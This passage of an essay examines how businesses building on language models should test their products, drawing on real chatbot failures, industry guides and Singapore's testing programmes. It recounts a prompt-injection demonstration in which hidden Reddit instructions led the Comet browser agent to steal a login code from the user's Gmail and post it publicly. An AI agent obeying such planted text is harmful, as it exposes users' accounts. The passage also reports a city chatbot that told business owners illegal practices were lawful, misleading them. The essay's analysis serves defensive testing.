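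A short set of questions written from the airline's own pages would probably have caught this. "Can I apply for the bereavement fare after my flight?" is an obvious one to include, because the policy there doesn't allow it. Someone could then have checked the reply against the page in a minute.

New York City's chatbot failed similarly, but on more subjects. The city launched it in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI services, to help business owners understand local rules. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords they could turn away tenants who used housing vouchers, and shops they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online and added stronger warnings about its answers.

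The right test here was a list of questions from the lawyers who enforce the rules, asked in the words a business owner would use. The journalists did not need clever attacks. A general safety benchmark would probably have missed the problem, since the replies were polite and contained nothing a standard filter looks for. The warnings did not help much, because business owners came to the chatbot to find out what the law was.

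The third case involves an agent. In August 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave described an attack on Comet, a rival browser from the AI company Perplexity. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent followed the instructions. It found the user's email address, requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted both the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. The attack was a demonstration rather than an actual theft, and Brave had a commercial interest in the story.

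Staufer and colleagues list several such weaknesses that security researchers found in Comet during 2025. They found no published safety evaluation of the agent, although Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection. A tester who planted a harmless command on a web page and asked Comet to summarize it might have discovered the problem before launch. Perplexity may have run a test like this with an attack that failed. Comet also had all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so a developer applying that rule would have seen the danger without testing.

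The right test is easy to name after a failure. The first two failures were easier to foresee than the third, though, because any test of an information service should start with whether the information is right. These three cases don't show how common such failures are, because an application that passed its tests and worked would not have made the news.

### The case for leaving it to application developers

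Providers leave most of this testing to application developers because the developers know the product's users, documents and tools. A provider's tests would not cover Air Canada's fare rules or New York's law on tips, for example.

This is a good argument about who should write the questions, but it doesn't show that the same people know how to test. A pharmacist can recognise a wrong dose without knowing how many correct answers it takes to show that wrong ones are acceptably rare. The developer's view of the product is also incomplete. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't anticipate every use of its agents and the business using them can't inspect the model, so nobody has a complete view of the product.

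In a 2023 analysis, New America called Meta's first guide "somewhat frustratingly inspecific" and said that Meta was placing a huge amount of trust in developers. It wanted worked examples of particular products and more guidance on defining a product's purpose, which the guide covered in about a paragraph. A chatbot that answers only questions about colleges, for instance, can reject everything else, so its developer has far fewer kinds of misuse to consider. New America still concluded that Meta's request was "a lot to ask, but it is not too much", since many security flaws come from a lack of care during development. It seems right both that developers can be responsible for testing and that they deserve better instructions.

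### The case against, and the replies

The most practical objection is the amount of work involved. The adversarial half of the airport's test took the two teams and the chatbot's developer about 140 hours combined. A pharmacy chain with 50,000 conversations a day can do that much testing, and if it can't, its chatbot probably shouldn't be giving dosing advice. A family that owns one pharmacy has neither the budget for it nor staff who know what a judge model is.

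But a family pharmacy would probably buy a finished assistant rather than build one from a bare model, and the seller could spread the cost of testing over hundreds of shops. This works only if the seller tests the assistant with realistic leaflets and the shop doesn't change it much afterwards. If the shop can rewrite the instructions or connect its own ordering system, it has become a developer again and may not realise it.

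Another complaint is that developers can't see the provider's test results, so they have to repeat those tests or guess. Providers can fairly reply that even full disclosure would leave the leaflets and the refund tool untested. Wan and colleagues also suggest that reporting a model's dangers could make lawsuits against providers more likely. That risk explains why providers withhold results, but it is a weaker justification for doing so, because a developer deciding whether to trust a model with Spanish-speaking customers needs the results in Spanish, and only the provider already has them.

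Critics also object that the guides set no minimum. The usual defence is that a poetry generator and a dosing assistant can't share a pass mark. That is true, but it is a less convincing reason to say nothing about method. A guide could tell developers to set a pass mark in advance and to report how many tests they ran and who graded them. These steps would make sense for a poetry generator too. The airport's experience suggests that developers want a number to compare themselves with and will use their own expectations if they don't get one.

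Finally, thousands of companies repeat the same work. Apart from agents made by Chinese developers, nearly all those that Staufer and colleagues studied rely mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. If 500 pharmacy businesses each spent 40 hours checking whether the same model would help a poisoner, they would spend 20,000 hours learning roughly the same thing. Some repetition is useful, because different testers find different faults and each business has its own instructions and filters. Still, the businesses would do more good by spending most of those hours on their own products.

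### Sharing the tests

Businesses in the same trade could share test sets. A medicine's leaflet is usually the same whichever shop sells it, so a pharmacists' association could write several thousand dosing questions, keep some secret, and let every member use the rest. Each pharmacy would then need to write only the questions about its own orders and refunds. Sharing test sets would have solved the problem that 13 of the 17 organisations in Singapore's pilot complained about.

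Sharing tests has limits. A customer service chatbot from Fourtitude, a company serving clients in Malaysia, needed tests on religion, race, politics and royalty. Drawing on that project, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026* (2025) reports that developers cannot "copy-paste" guardrails from one setting to another. The same is probably true of many tests. For agents, AI Verify Foundation considers benchmarks more useful for checking single components than the finished product. Two companies can also get different results from the same set of questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that when several governments' AI safety institutes ran tests together, they found that small differences in method could have a large effect. A shared set of tests therefore needs shared instructions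 for running and grading it.

### Tools from the provider

Providers could also run more of the tests themselves or supply tools that do. Several platforms for building agents already offer optional guardrails, but Staufer and colleagues found less information about protections that are on by default. Defaults matter more because they reach developers who never open the guide. For example, a platform could require every agent to go through a basic set of prompt-injection attempts, and show the developer the results, before publishing it.

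Automation would reduce the work this testing takes. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents*, Google and three Singapore government agencies spent about four months from August 2025 trying out agents that operate a computer as a person would. One of the tasks was to test chatbots before the government released them. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox*, a law firm's summary, says the agents could test reliably at scale in various languages and greatly reduced the manual work, though they made some errors. The summary gives no error rate, and Google sells such agents.

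A provider that offers a testing tool would be checking products that earn it money, so it has some reason to make the tests easy to pass. It can also withdraw the tool, as OpenAI did with its evaluation service. Developers should treat a pass as only a first check.

### Independent testers

Outside testers bring skills that most businesses lack, and they are more independent than the developer's own staff, although the developer usually chooses and pays them. However, there are few outside testers. Singapore turned its pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the OECD dates to July 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of only 30 applications, from 14 sectors, by May 2026. These included products that particularly need outside testing, such as a hospital chatbot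 that answers junior doctors' questions about medication doses and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

Buyers also need some way to tell a good tester from a bad one. In a guest column in the pilot's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts. That many independent prompts would give only about a 63% chance of seeing such a failure at least once, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. At Changi Airport the same firm ran about 100 conversations on each topic, which the published account calls "statistically robust". If all 100 went well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. A test of that size may be enough for questions about airport shops, but it would badly mislead a pharmacy that relied on it for doses.

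Singapore announced an accreditation programme for AI testers on 18 May 2026. It is meant to recognise competent firms and set out what good testing looks like. Accreditation should help with mistakes like the one above if the assessors check a firm's statistics as well as its procedures. It won't make testing cheaper, and may make it more expensive. The public also won't learn much from it unless the firms' customers agree to publish results, which Singapore's pilot did not require.

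### Telling developers more

Fuller disclosure by providers would take less work than most of these remedies, since the results often already exist. The pharmacy would benefit most from scores for each language, with and without the provider's safeguards, and from a clear record of which version the provider tested. Six of the 13 providers that Wan and colleagues scored, including Amazon and Meta, had no published procedure for naming and retiring versions. A developer using a model from one of these six may struggle to tell whether last month's test still applies.

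IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything the researchers asked about and stay in business. Most companies have not done the same, and they face little commercial pressure to. Staufer and colleagues conclude from their results that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to require it. Requirements would produce more documents, but those documents might not be useful.

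### Dividing the work

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, has tried to set out who should do what. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* began in 2023 as advice for model providers. The organisation later added three other groups after readers asked about their roles. Adapters fine-tune or otherwise modify a model, hosting services make models available to download or run, and application developers build the products. The organisation's checklist for openly released models lists a main actor for each measure and often a secondary one. The last column of the table applies this scheme to the pharmacy.

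| Measure | Main actor | Secondary actor | In the pharmacy's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and misuse tests before a model's release | Model provider | Adapters and application developers | The provider tests whether the model helps with poisoning |
| Guidance and tools for developers | Model provider | Adapters | The provider says which languages it tested |
| Safety measures for a particular use | Adapters and application developers | None named | The chain tests doses, referrals and refunds |
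| Review of the models on a hosting site | Hosting service | None named | The host checks whether a medical fine-tune comes with evidence of testing |
| Monitoring of misuse and complaints | Model provider and application developers | Adapters | The chain reads reports from customers |
| Withdrawal of a faulty model | Model provider and hosting service | Adapters | The host stops offering the fine-tune |

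The scheme is most useful for adapters and hosts, whom the responsible use guides mostly ignore. A pharmacy that downloads a medical fine-tune may assume that the original provider's test results still apply, but fine-tuning can make them invalid. Under the scheme, the adapter should have tested the fine-tune, and the host could ask for the evidence. Partnership on AI recognises that checking every model before it goes online would slow down people who release new versions often, and might turn a neutral host into something like a publisher.

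The checklist is less help when money is short. It acknowledges that safety measures for a particular use can strain small organisations, but does not say who should pay for them or how much testing is enough. It says a secondary actor "should consider, adapt, or support" a measure, which could mean considering it and doing nothing more. The largest gap may be in what happens after someone finds a fault. If the chain's pharmacists discover that the model sometimes gives the adult dose when asked in Spanish about a child, the chain can block those questions on its own website within the hour. The checklist asks providers to have a channel for reporting such problems, but it sets no deadline for fixing them and does not require the provider to warn the other pharmacies that use the same model.
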